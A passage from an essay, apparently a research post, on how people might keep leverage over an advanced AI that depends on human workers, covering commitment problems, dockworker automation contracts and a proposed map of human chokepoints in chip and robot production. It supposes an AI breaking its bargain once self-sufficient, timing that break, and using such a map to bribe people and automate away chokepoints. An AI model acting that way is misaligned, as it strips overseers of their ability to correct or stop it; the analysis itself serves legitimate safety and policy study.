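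An uncertain end date would be safer than a known one. If the dependence has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, the AI can always expect it to last another 20 years, so until it ends, the AI would expect to lose as much by breaking the bargain in one year as in any other. But an AI that ran the economy would choose what to automate and would probably know the end date better than anyone else. The bargain dnhkng proposes would therefore give the AI control over how long people kept their leverage.

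People who expected to lose their leverage would also have a reason to use it early. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to honor a deal later. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same temptation between states. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China tested a bomb in 1964 and the United States didn't attack, so expecting to lose an advantage doesn't always lead to war. But the United States still had a far larger arsenal after 1964, whereas people might have little left to bargain with once an AI no longer needed them.

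Yamakawa's leverage and dnhkng's bargain could therefore work for a while, but both would probably fail before the AI became self-sufficient. They would last longer if people kept renewing the AI's dependence on them, as the dockworkers did when they carried the ban on full automation from one contract into the next. People would have to secure each renewal while a strike would still hurt. They would also have to keep some steps in human hands at the newest chip plants and robot factories, because an AI would soon have little use for the old ones.

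### A map of the people AI needs

Choosing which steps to keep in human hands requires knowing which ones people do now and which ones machines do. Cotra's proposed map of AI production would record this. A researcher could start by finding out how automated TSMC is. The map would also show how many people, machines and power stations it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, and researchers would update it as robots took over more of the work.

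Cotra thinks weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. She would want to know whether AI needed a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, and whether they had to be experts or could just follow an AI's instructions.

The map would need to show the narrowest step as well as the total number of workers. Suppose AI depends on ten million workers, including 200 engineers at one plant who would take years to replace. If robots took over most of the mining and transport, the total might fall to one million, but the 200 engineers could still stop production. If a company instead trained an AI to do those engineers' work, the total would hardly change, but people would have lost their best chokepoint. The second change would be more dangerous, and anyone who tracked only the total would miss it.

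Parts of such a map may soon exist for other reasons. Investing News Network reports that the G7 has set up a non-binding alliance to track stockpiles of critical minerals and share data on supply crises with the IEA. The dockworkers and their employers also promised in their contract to develop a verifiable system for auditing the jobs that new technology creates. Chip companies would be harder to survey because they treat details of their production as trade secrets, but a government could make reporting a condition of its subsidies.

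An AI or a hostile state could also use a complete map to decide whom to bribe and which jobs to automate first. Researchers could publish the totals and their trends while a regulator kept the names of sites and teams confidential. The regulator would have to store those names where the AI systems it was monitoring could not read them.
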